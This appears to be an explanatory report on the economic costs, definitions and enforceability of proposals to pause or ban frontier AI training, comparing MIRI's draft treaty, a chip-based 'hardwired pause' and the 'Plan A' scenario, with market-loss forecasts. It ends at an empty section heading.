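# Pausing or banning frontier AI development: what it would cost, whether it could work, and how it compares with the alternatives

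## The proposal and the dispute over its cost

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the development of frontier AI, either for some years or permanently. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Supporters of a stop fear that this work will lead to superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. Critics reply that a stop would wreck the economy or that governments could not enforce it, and they often argue both.

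A company trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, which its computers gradually change until the network performs well. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Both training and inference need AI chips (also called GPUs, or graphics processing units), which do very many simple calculations at once. Companies house thousands of these chips in data centres with heavy power supply and cooling. A law against training would leave existing chatbots running, so companies would still need hardware for inference. But they would no longer need it for training, and the case for buying it for inference would weaken too, since investors in data centres are betting partly on models that do not exist yet.

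A pause stops frontier training for a set time or until developers meet stated conditions. A ban is a legal prohibition of frontier training with no end date. Their economic effects differ because people expect different things. If a government halts training for six months and everyone believes it will end on time, a company can keep its staff, finish its data centre and release its next model half a year late. Under a ban, the company would drop the next model from its plans. A pause that lasts until researchers can show superintelligence to be safe falls in between, because nobody knows when that would be. Investors might price it much like a ban, and they might also doubt a government's promise that a short pause will stay short.

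### The exchange of September 2025

The argument over cost sharpened in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore agree to halt large-scale AI development worldwide. Under their proposal, nobody could lawfully own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

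Clara Collier noted in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, that frontier training runs used tens of thousands of GPUs. She wrote that, to more mainstream AI safety organisations, the book's position meant rejecting valuable work in favour of policies that could not be implemented and "would tank the global economy if they were". She wrote nothing else about economics, and gave no figure for the damage or explanation of how it would happen. She presented the claim as those organisations' opinion, though nothing in the review suggests that she disagrees.

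Max Harms, who works at MIRI, took the claim as Collier's own in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), whose title abbreviates the book's, and asked what the mechanism was supposed to be. He granted that eight chips may not sound like much, but pointed out that they cost over $200,000. He quoted from the book's online supplement, which prices Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, at around $30,000, or about $240,000 for eight. The H100 also needs a data centre for its power and cooling, so hardly anyone keeps one at home. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that most people would not feel a ban at all. ChatGPT would still be available, though it would change less often, and people could keep working out how to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares also favoured exemptions for medical AI, provided the systems were overseen and avoided "dangerous generality".

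Eight chips cost enough that a household or a small firm would rarely run into the limit, but the worry Collier had reported was broader. The cost of the limit depends on the companies far above it, which own tens of thousands of chips. Harms also described the policy as "international compute monitoring", but Yudkowsky and Soares want the monitoring in order to enforce a halt, and any large cost would come from the halt. His puzzlement would be fair if the policy were only monitoring, because an inspector can count chips without stopping anyone from using them.

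Harms then built a stronger argument on Collier's behalf. If the next generation of AI would bring huge economic gains and would not kill anyone, a world that declines to build it ends up much poorer than it could have been. He accepted the logic but doubted that anyone could know the premise to be true, given the danger. He also thought it "extremely bad form" to call such an outcome tanking the economy, since normal economic progress would continue and people would not be getting poorer. In a footnote he conceded that Nvidia's share price would fall, and presumably those of other technology companies, but he held that such prices reflect gains the market expects and has not yet received.

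That argument overlooks some of the people who would get poorer. A builder who lost a data centre contract, or a pensioner whose fund held a lot of Nvidia stock, would be worse off whatever happened to the rest of the economy. Harms gave no estimate of how many such people there would be.

Collier replied in the comments under his post but did not address the economics. She wrote that she had no time for every point, and kept mostly to the question of how suddenly a dangerous AI might appear. She also rejected the book's claim that everyone would certainly die, but said she would agree with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of it. Both sides of this dispute over cost therefore took the danger seriously, as did others. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses from the same month, includes the reviewer Peter Wildeford, who found the book's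 central claims overconfident and warned of the costs of shutting down AI development, but still called the book a much-needed piece of the debate.

### The commenters' guesses

Other readers of Harms's post supplied the mechanism he had asked for. One estimated that more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, was "downstream of AI", and that AI investment made up a good part of current US economic growth, perhaps 20%. The commenter therefore thought a ban on further development would cause a large market crash and a US recession, though perhaps a small one, but left open whether this would count as tanking the global economy. These were passing guesses made in 2025, and the commenter put a question mark after the 20%. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, a later and more detailed forecast, gives a median fall of 27.8% in the S&P 500, based on assumptions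 its author calls "fairly arbitrary".

The 20% figure is a share of growth, and 20% of growth is much less than 20% of output. Suppose the US economy grows by 2% a year and rising AI investment accounts for 20% of that growth. If AI investment stops rising, growth falls to 1.6%, which is not a recession. For a recession to occur, AI investment would have to fall well below its present level, or the crash would have to frighten households and other firms into spending less. A ban could easily cause both, but the 20% figure alone doesn't show that it would cause either.

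Another reader answered that tanking the economy was plainly the wrong phrase, because it suggests a measure that is politically impossible or obviously not worth doing. This reader claimed that governments pass policies all the time that cut growth by a fifth, and that the economic costs are "of course pretty trivial" for anyone who accepts the premise of the book. The reply is odd because the reader took the phrase to imply a major market crash, which is exactly what the other commenter had predicted.

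A further objection was that the concern was slower growth, not a short dip. On this view, a ban would cut off the main source of growth behind the high valuations, and slower growth keeps most of humanity from living as people in rich countries do. The commenter considered slowing world growth by a couple of percentage points a very high cost, though plausibly worth it. One participant was willing to apply the phrase to the Smoot-Hawley tariff, the American trade law of 1930, and to some of Donald Trump's tariff plans, and recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare their programme with fighting the Second World War, which probably cost more. This participant thought critics could fairly call the plan expensive, but that the alternative was far more expensive.

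A commenter in the thread proposed that an economy tanks when the S&P 500 and similar indices fall by more than 10%. The book's plan would meet that definition. Other safety researchers' plans probably would too, though less severely, because they also stop or slow AI progress at some stage. The example given was a proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. As the commenter described it, the proposal would let development run until AI speeds up AI research thirtyfold, then halt it until researchers know how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If the comparison is right, the book and the mainstream differ less in economic cost than Collier's sentence implies. The 10% threshold is low, however, since American share prices fell by well over that in 2022 and no recession followed.

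### Market value, output and welfare

Much of this disagreement arises because people are counting different things. For example, an economy could produce $30 trillion of goods and services a year and have listed companies worth $60 trillion in total.

Market value is what investors will pay today for companies' future profits. If share prices in the imaginary economy fall by 10% on the day of a ban, $6 trillion of market value disappears, but every factory and office still produces as much as it did the day before.

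Output is what the economy produces in a year. If it shrinks by 1%, from $30 trillion to $29.7 trillion, people have $300 billion less to spend or invest that year, and some lose their jobs.

Future welfare is how well people's lives go in later years. Income is a proxy for much of it, but health, safety and survival also count. If the economy grows by 2% a year instead of 3% for ten years, its annual output at the end will be $36.6 trillion rather than $40.3 trillion. People will then be about 9% poorer than they could have been, even without a recession.

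Harms measured the cost of a ban by its effect on output. He accepted in his footnote that market value would fall, and in his stronger version of Collier's argument that later income would be lost. He denied only that people would become poorer than they are now. The commenter with the 10% threshold measured the cost by market value, and the one who wrote about lives in poorer countries measured it by future welfare. All three could be right, since a ban might cut share prices by a tenth, leave this year's output nearly unchanged, and make people in 2040 much poorer than they would otherwise be. Harms would have to dispute only the guess of a small recession on the facts.

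Adding the three amounts together would count some losses twice, because share prices already reflect expected profits. If a ban lowered share prices by $6 trillion and profits later fell by the amount investors had foreseen, both figures would be measures of the same loss. Market value is also a poor measure of welfare. It leaves out what customers gain from a product beyond the price they pay, and it includes profits that one company would merely have taken from another. If investors were too optimistic about AI before the ban, some of the $6 trillion would have been lost even without one.

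The immediate loss from a pause is the fall in share prices, investment and output in the first year or so after it begins. Forgone growth is the income and other benefits that would have come later without the pause. A government can use an estimate of the immediate loss to predict political resistance and hardship, but the estimate is little help in judging whether the measure is worthwhile over thirty years.

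The danger from AI also belongs under future welfare, where it counts in favour of a ban. This is why one reader could dismiss the costs as trivial. Anyone who is sure that superintelligence will otherwise kill everybody would support a ban however far the S&P 500 fell. For someone who puts the chance at a few per cent, or who doubts that a ban would reduce it much, the size of the economic loss can decide whether a ban is worthwhile.

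### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2025 this was an argument among the readers of a book, but a year later the heads of leading AI companies were asking for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. By then some companies had already interrupted part of their training over safety. Pacing is looser than a pause, and much looser than a ban, but it raises the same question of what slower development would cost.

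Governments have so far declined to stop frontier AI development. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026), and the accord he signed with six technology companies at the end of that month is voluntary. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. US Senator Bernie Sanders has announced legislation for a moratorium on building new AI data centres, which would restrict the supply of computing power without banning training itself.

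## Defining what a pause or ban would stop

A moratorium on new data centres, a six-month halt in training and a treaty lasting decades would all slow frontier AI, but their costs would differ greatly. A construction company, for example, would lose its next contract under the moratorium but might lose nothing under the six-month halt. Estimating the cost of a pause therefore requires knowing what it prohibits, the size above which the prohibition applies, how long it lasts, what would end it, which countries it binds and what it exempts.

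The effects of a pause or ban depend most on which activity it prohibits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes training, post-training and inference (running the model). Post-training is the shorter further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. A ban on inference, unlike one on training, would switch off the chatbots people already use. But if somebody had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to restrict inference too, which would make the measure far more expensive.

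A halt in training also frees chips, and somebody has to decide how to use them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares a pause in which every chip serves customers with one in which the freed chips go to safety research. Suppose a company uses 60 of every 100 chips to develop models and 40 to serve customers. Using all 100 to serve customers would give them two and a half times as much computing power as before, and prices would probably fall. If the 60 went to safety research, customers would notice no change, and the company would be paying for chips that earn nothing.

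Some companies are also further ahead than others. *AI breakout time* (2026) points out that a government could freeze each company at its present level or let the weaker ones catch up with the leader. Companies allowed to catch up would keep buying training chips after the pause began.

The word "frontier" is too vague for a law. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) found no agreed definition: some authors define it by comparison with the most advanced models, others by dangerous abilities or the computation used in training. Lawmakers have often used computation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. A US executive order, since rescinded,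 required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds were set to trigger extra paperwork, whereas a ban would require companies to stop training at its threshold.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's proposal has become more exact since the book, which set the limit for unmonitored chips at eight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025, sets the limit at sixteen H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth of hardware. Both limits apply only to unmonitored chips, so a company with 100,000 chips could keep them if they were in a facility where inspectors could confirm what they were being used for.

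The cap would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training.

These limits fall well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and that by 2025 developers had trained some 30 models with more than 10²⁵. Many companies that have never competed for the lead would therefore have to stop making new general-purpose models as large as their current ones.

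The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is fairly optimistic, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A university laboratory with sixteen chips could do a good deal of ordinary research outside a monitored facility but could not easily train a forbidden model there.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is controversial. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, so a cap on training computation would not limit ability for long. They would therefore restrict work on better methods for training general-purpose models, on training across scattered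 computers, and on more efficient AI chips. The chip restriction has a drawback, because more efficient chips would also make existing models cheaper to use.

The exemptions cover narrow systems, including those for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The treaty's technical body could also authorise specialised training runs, such as those for medicine. A hospital could therefore commission a model that only reads scans, but not a large new general-purpose model that also reads them.

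The United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. A signatory could withdraw with twelve months' notice, and the parties would hold a review conference every three years. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page of the book's online supplement, shows that Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to bind governments as well as companies.

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and agree on which methods work. Governments would also need controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project, and could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. They grant that a pause of around five years might reduce the danger substantially, but doubt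 it would be enough. They accept that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets".

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop producing training-capable chips, which can train frontier models when used in large numbers, and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. Owners would register the training-capable chips they already had, and inspectors would check that nobody was training on them. These chips would go out of service as inference-only chips arrived.

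Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen give no limit in FLOP in the Mint article that sets out their plan. They concede that it may be impossible to detect a small model trained on a single computer. They are concerned with models well beyond today's best, which would take hundreds of thousands of chips months or years to train. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, took more than 100,000 chips four to six months. In practice, a small developer could probably escape the hardwired pause for as long as its machines lasted, even if its model were larger than MIRI's treaty would allow.

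The ten-year length is uncertain because the proposal ties it to how quickly training becomes more efficient. The proposal evidently assumes, then, that some of the research MIRI would restrict will continue. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that took 100,000 chips in 2026 would take about 400 of the same chips in 2031 and two in 2036, few enough for a cheat to find anywhere. The pause could last a decade only if efficiency improved much more slowly than that. This is possible, since researchers need training-capable chips to test new methods.

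The United States and China would both take part, preferably with other states. Holliday thought the United States could also pause alone for a time to interest China in joining. The article in Mint suggests that countries could exempt internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. It also warns that the developers of existing models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. With no new rivals, a company with one of the few good models could raise its prices.

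### How an inference-only chip differs

When a chip runs a finished model, a process called inference, it multiplies numbers that represent the user's text by the model's weights, the adjustable numbers set during training. The result determines the next word or part of a word, and the weights don't change. In training, the computer runs an example through the network in the same way, but then measures the error and works backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to it. It adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process with more examples. Training therefore needs more memory for intermediate results than inference does, and a greater capacity to write new weights.

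Training also needs fast connections between chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that after each step, every GPU has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips have to work as one machine. A much smaller group of chips can answer a customer's question without waiting for the rest of the data centre.

A designer who wanted to prevent training could therefore leave out the operations for working backwards, slow down the links between chips, or make the weights impossible to change. Holliday described the inference-only chip as one that restricts the operations training needs. Making the chip slow at arithmetic would not be a good solution. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* says that inference begins by processing all of the user's text at once, which takes a lot of parallel arithmetic. A chip too weak for training might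 be too weak for that step too.

Manufacturers already make specialised chips, but they do so for efficiency. Google built its first Tensor Processing Unit for inference and its second for training, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPUs are still the default choice for training and flexible inference, while custom chips suit steady, high-volume inference. An inference chip only has to be good at inference to sell, but a treaty would need one that stayed useless for training even if a government's engineers tried to adapt it.

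The closest thing on the market may be the HC1, made by the Toronto company Taalas. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that Taalas etches the weights of a single small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into the chip. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, but nobody had published an independent test when AI Central wrote. The model's 8 billion weights fill a large chip, so a trillion-weight model would need about 125 chips at the same density.

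The Finnish trade publication ETN objects that nobody can correct, fine-tune or replace the etched model without making a new chip. The HC1 does have some memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, but somebody has to train them on another chip first. Buyers have had little reason to commit to one model when a better one appears every few months. Eichengreen and his co-authors point out that a pause would make such chips more attractive, because the model would stay current for years.

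Inference-only chips would not freeze AI completely. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that inference has become central to training. Developers let a model attempt many tasks and then train on its best attempts, and an inference-only chip could produce those attempts for a later or secret training run. A finished model can also give better answers when it uses more computation on each question. Users would therefore lose somewhat less under the hardwired pause than under a complete freeze, but the pause would also do less to hold back dangerous abilities.

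### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Subtitled "Plan A", it is a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries reach an agreement in 2029 but don't pause until 2035, at the level of top human experts, and they resume in 2040, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Before 2035 the existing companies keep training and selling models, but only in licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, describes a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same rate. A capability ceiling addresses what people fear more directly than a FLOP limit does, but a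 developer can calculate a run's FLOP before it starts, while nobody can reliably predict how capable the finished model will be.

The pause lasts five years by the scenario's dates, but Astral Codex Ten mentions a plan for about ten years of work on alignment at that level, and Semafor wrote of a pause of "a couple of years". In the scenario, training resumes once the governments are very certain that their AI systems are aligned. Astral Codex Ten describes 2040 as partly a narrative convenience and would wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

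Plan A has few sectoral exemptions because it permits most uses. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and in the scenario the economy grows far faster than any country's ever has. But the United States and China confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all parties monitor, so a company could not put a highly automated factory wherever it liked. Other countries join under the same rules, and each regulates its own companies.

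*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that if the deal broke down, governments would destroy the computing power added since it began, possibly with kill switches controlled by the rival. Data centre owners would bear this unusual risk, and investors would want a higher return from a building that a foreign government could disable.

### What would continue

Some entries in the table are inferences from the rules above, especially those for the hardwired pause, because that proposal focuses on chips and covers particular uses in less detail.

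| Activity | MIRI's draft agreement | Hardwired pause | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chatbots | Continue in monitored data centres | Continue, and move to inference-only chips | Continue until better models replace them |
| Adaptation of existing models | Continues up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval above 10²² | New instructions and documents still work; changing weights becomes difficult as old chips retire | Continues in licensed data centres, below the ceiling |
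| New software built on existing models | Continues | Continues | Continues, with stronger models each year until 2035 |
| Medical and scientific AI | Narrow systems continue; larger specialised runs need permission | Existing models continue; new training might take place in scientific preserves | Expands, with monitoring of dangerous biology |
| Robotics | Industrial automation and self-driving cars continue; robots get no large new general-purpose model | Robots can run approved models; large new control models would need a preserve or old chips | Expands, with the fastest growth inside monitored zones |
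| Chip making | Continues under monitoring; research on better AI chips stops or needs approval | Inference-only chips replace training-capable ones | Continues, but chips go only to licensed data centres |

The two proposals would affect chip makers differently. Under the hardwired pause, they would lose their most profitable product, but their customers would eventually have to replace every training-capable chip. MIRI's agreement would let customers keep the chips they have. Manufacturers might then sell very few new ones, because there would be no more frontier training to supply and they would have no better chip to offer.

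### A customer-service firm and a laboratory

Under MIRI's agreement, an insurer that uses a 2026 model to answer customers' emails could keep doing so. It would lose only the better model it might have bought in 2027 or 2030. It could still give its current model new policy documents to read, and could have the model fine-tuned. Engineers estimate that fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100,000 old exchanges of 500 tokens each would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of the amount at which monitoring starts.

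Under the hardwired pause, the insurer would also keep its service, which may become faster and cheaper once its supplier has moved to chips made for that model. But fine-tuning would become harder to buy, and by 2036 the insurer would be using a model whose knowledge stopped ten years earlier. It could still give the model documents containing recent facts, but it would depend heavily on its supplier and might pay more as a result. Under Plan A, the insurer could switch to a better model almost every year until 2035, and the models available during the pause could probably do most of its office work.

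A laboratory planning its next model has much more to lose. If the training run needs 10²⁷ FLOP, it is a thousand times over the limit in MIRI's agreement, and the laboratory would have to cancel it. Its researchers could not legally look for a way to reach the same result with less compute. The laboratory could still work on safety, build narrow systems or sell access to its 2026 models, but it could not build the superintelligence its shareholders invested in.

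The hardwired pause would also cancel the run, but the laboratory could keep looking for better methods and would have a date, though an uncertain one, when it might train again. It might therefore keep a research team together for ten years, which would make little sense under a ban that could last for decades. It would have to replace its training-capable chips, some of them nearly new, but could use the old ones to serve customers until the replacements arrived.

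Under Plan A, the laboratory could train its next model and several after it, as long as each stayed below the ceiling. It would lose much of the reward for being first, because its Chinese competitors would have the same ceiling at the same time. In 2035 it would have to stop for about five years, but by then it would be selling systems as capable as the best human experts.

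## Estimating the immediate loss in markets and investment

A laboratory that cancels a training run also cancels orders for chips, buildings and power, and its investors lose money the same day. People with no connection to AI could then suffer if households spend less, companies build less, or lenders take losses.

If share prices fall by 28%, a couple near retirement with $500,000 in shares loses $140,000 on paper. They won't cut their spending by nearly that much, but they may put off a new kitchen, which leaves the kitchen fitter with less to spend too. Economists call this the wealth effect. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek measured it in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021) by comparing American counties where people own a lot of stock with counties where they own little. They estimated that spending changes by about 3.2 cents a year for every dollar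 of stock wealth gained or lost. At that rate, the couple would spend about $4,500 less a year.

Cancelled investment reduces output more directly. When a company cancels a planned data centre, electrical contractors, concrete suppliers and chip factories lose orders, and some of them lay off workers. But a company would probably finish a data centre that was nearly complete, since it would earn nothing from an unfinished one.

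The effect on lenders is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre, expecting an AI company to rent it for fifteen years. If the tenant pulls out and the building's value falls to $6 billion, the lender could lose $2 billion. It may then refuse loans even to businesses that have never used AI, such as a brewery. The economist Charles Kindleberger found a similar pattern in centuries of financial crises, in which asset prices fell but the debts remained, according to Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026).

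### How much of the economy depends on AI

The S&P 500 gained 93%, or nearly $33 trillion, between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and September 2026, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, which implies a total value of around $68 trillion. Twenty companies, most of them closely involved in AI, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gain, and Nvidia alone for about 16%. Planet Money reported J.P. Morgan's finding that 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the index's rise since early 2024.

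These are shares of the increase, and a pause would not wipe out all of it. Alphabet, for example, made a great deal of money from advertising before ChatGPT existed and would continue to. Still, if American households owned all the new stock wealth, the 3.2-cent estimate implies that they now spend about $1 trillion a year more because of it. Recent data fit the idea that stock wealth supports spending. Consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while workers' total pay, adjusted for inflation, had risen by only 0.6% over the year. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* attributes much of the difference to richer households spending their stock gains.

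AI also dominates the growth of business investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported that business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, with spending on computers and related equipment up 37.4% and software up 9.6%. Outside AI, there was little growth. The National Memo found that companies' spending on structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that their spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. A chart by the asset manager Vanguard shows AI investment rising by about 1.1% of GDP in less than four years, generally faster than in the four earlier investment booms it includes.

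The level of investment is harder to estimate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. American businesses invest between $4 trillion and $5 trillion a year, so these four companies would account for about a sixth of the total if they spent it all in the United States. Some of that spending is abroad and some is unrelated to AI, but other companies are also building AI data centres.

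### Why imports shrink the effect on GDP

Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth vary widely. According to NDTV, Bloomberg Economics attributed about half of the past year's roughly 2% growth, or about one percentage point, to AI investment. J.P. Morgan's *Is AI already driving US growth* puts the contribution at 1.1 points for the first half of 2025, while Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts it at only 0.4 points for 2025 as a whole.

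Much of the variation probably comes from how each estimate treats imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If a company in Texas spends $40,000 on a chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $40,000, imports rise by $40,000, and American GDP doesn't change. If the company then pays $10,000 to local electricians to install and power the chip, GDP rises by $10,000. Cancelling this $50,000 project would therefore reduce GDP by only $10,000.

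In a November 2026 discussion with Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein, the economist Jason Furman estimated that about 75% of data-centre investment is imported, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Krugman concluded that a fall in spending would mostly affect Taiwan and Korea. Furman put the boom's contribution to American growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. That is more than the quarter of Bloomberg's one point that would remain after subtracting imports, perhaps because he also counted software and research, which American companies mostly produce at home.

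In the third quarter of 2026, AI's net contribution to American growth was close to zero. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted. Analysts at the firm Eyler calculated that AI equipment imports took 1.5 points off growth, which officials had by then revised up to 4.3%, and an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, presented AI investment as a drag on the economy. The 1.5-point figure omits the roughly equal amount that the same machines added to growth as investment. The quarter was also unusual, because companies were bringing forward some purchases to avoid a tariff due in December.

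### McCluskey's forecast

The forecast of a 27.8% fall in the S&P 500, mentioned earlier, comes from *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, a May 2026 post by the individual investor Peter McCluskey on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He wrote it partly out of concern for his own investments. About a third of his net worth was in Micron, a memory chip maker, and he also held shares in Alphabet, Dell and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. He was selling some of his AI shares because he thought that even a debate about a pause might hurt them within a year. But he also expects to support a pause once one becomes politically feasible, and has given money for research on verifying that other parties comply. His interests so far don't suggest an obvious bias in either direction.

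In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts development for two years from the start of 2028. The restrictions cover data centres above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI of 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. Other high-performance computing slows by 15%, because regulators cannot always separate it from the work they want to stop. Robotics continues almost as before. In 2030 training resumes under moderate regulation, at half its unregulated pace.

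He divides the market into five groups. The values below are his forecasts for the eve of the pause.

| Group | Value before the pause | Fall at once | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Other S&P 500 companies | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
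| S&P 500 in total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

Market value first falls by $20.02 trillion, and the loss is still $12.69 trillion a year later. The total includes the frontier laboratories, although OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet listed their shares in September 2026. The laboratories lose the largest share of their value, since their worth to investors depends mainly on models they haven't built yet. The hyperscalers, which own the largest data centres, lose a smaller share because they also sell advertising, office software and ordinary computing. Their loss of $7.5 trillion is still the largest in the table because they are such large companies.

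Companies outside AI account for more than half of the recovery. McCluskey expects investors to overreact briefly, partly because of margin calls, which force people who bought shares with borrowed money to sell when prices fall. He also expects interest rates to be about 7% in 2029 if there is a pause, because AI companies would borrow less, and 11% if there isn't. An investor who can earn 11% from a safe bond won't pay much for a supermarket's future profits. At 7%, the supermarket's shares are more attractive, which helps make up for weaker growth.

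### What his result depends on

McCluskey reran the model with different assumptions, usually changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Range tested | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 0.4 to 0.95 | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training | 0.25 to 0.8 | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Yearly growth in available computing power | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% |
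| Pace of AI progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% |
| How many easy gains AI still has ahead of it | Low to high | 27.1% to 28.4% |

The fall was 18.9% when he set the first two assumptions low and 35.9% when he set both high. Even his mildest case would be a serious crash. But he published no table for some choices that may matter as much, including the size of the overreaction and whether AI shares were already too expensive.

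The length of the pause makes surprisingly little difference because, in his yearly revenue figures, the largest loss comes in the first year. In 2028, when the pause begins, AI revenue falls by 2% instead of growing by 63%. It then grows by 33.4% in the second year and by 37.7% in 2030, when training resumes. A third year of pause would therefore lower that year's growth only from nearly 38% to perhaps 33%.

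The slower growth after the pause lasts much longer than the pause itself. From 2030 on, AI revenue grows each year at 65% of the rate it would have reached without a pause, and the gap compounds, so revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion instead of $200.6 trillion. If growth returned to its full rate in 2030, revenue in 2040 would be about $100 trillion. Each extra year of pause would also cost far more in that case, because it would replace a year of nearly 60% growth. The length of the pause matters little only because McCluskey expects governments to hold AI back after it ends.

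A government that wanted to limit the crash would therefore do better to promise faster development afterwards than to shorten the pause, provided investors believed the promise. On McCluskey's figures, allowing 75% of the unregulated pace after the pause instead of 50% makes the fall 3.3 points smaller, while halving the pause from two years to one makes it only 0.3 points smaller. McCluskey did not model a permanent ban, which would presumably cause a larger fall than any in the table above because it would allow no frontier training afterwards.

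### Testing the assumptions

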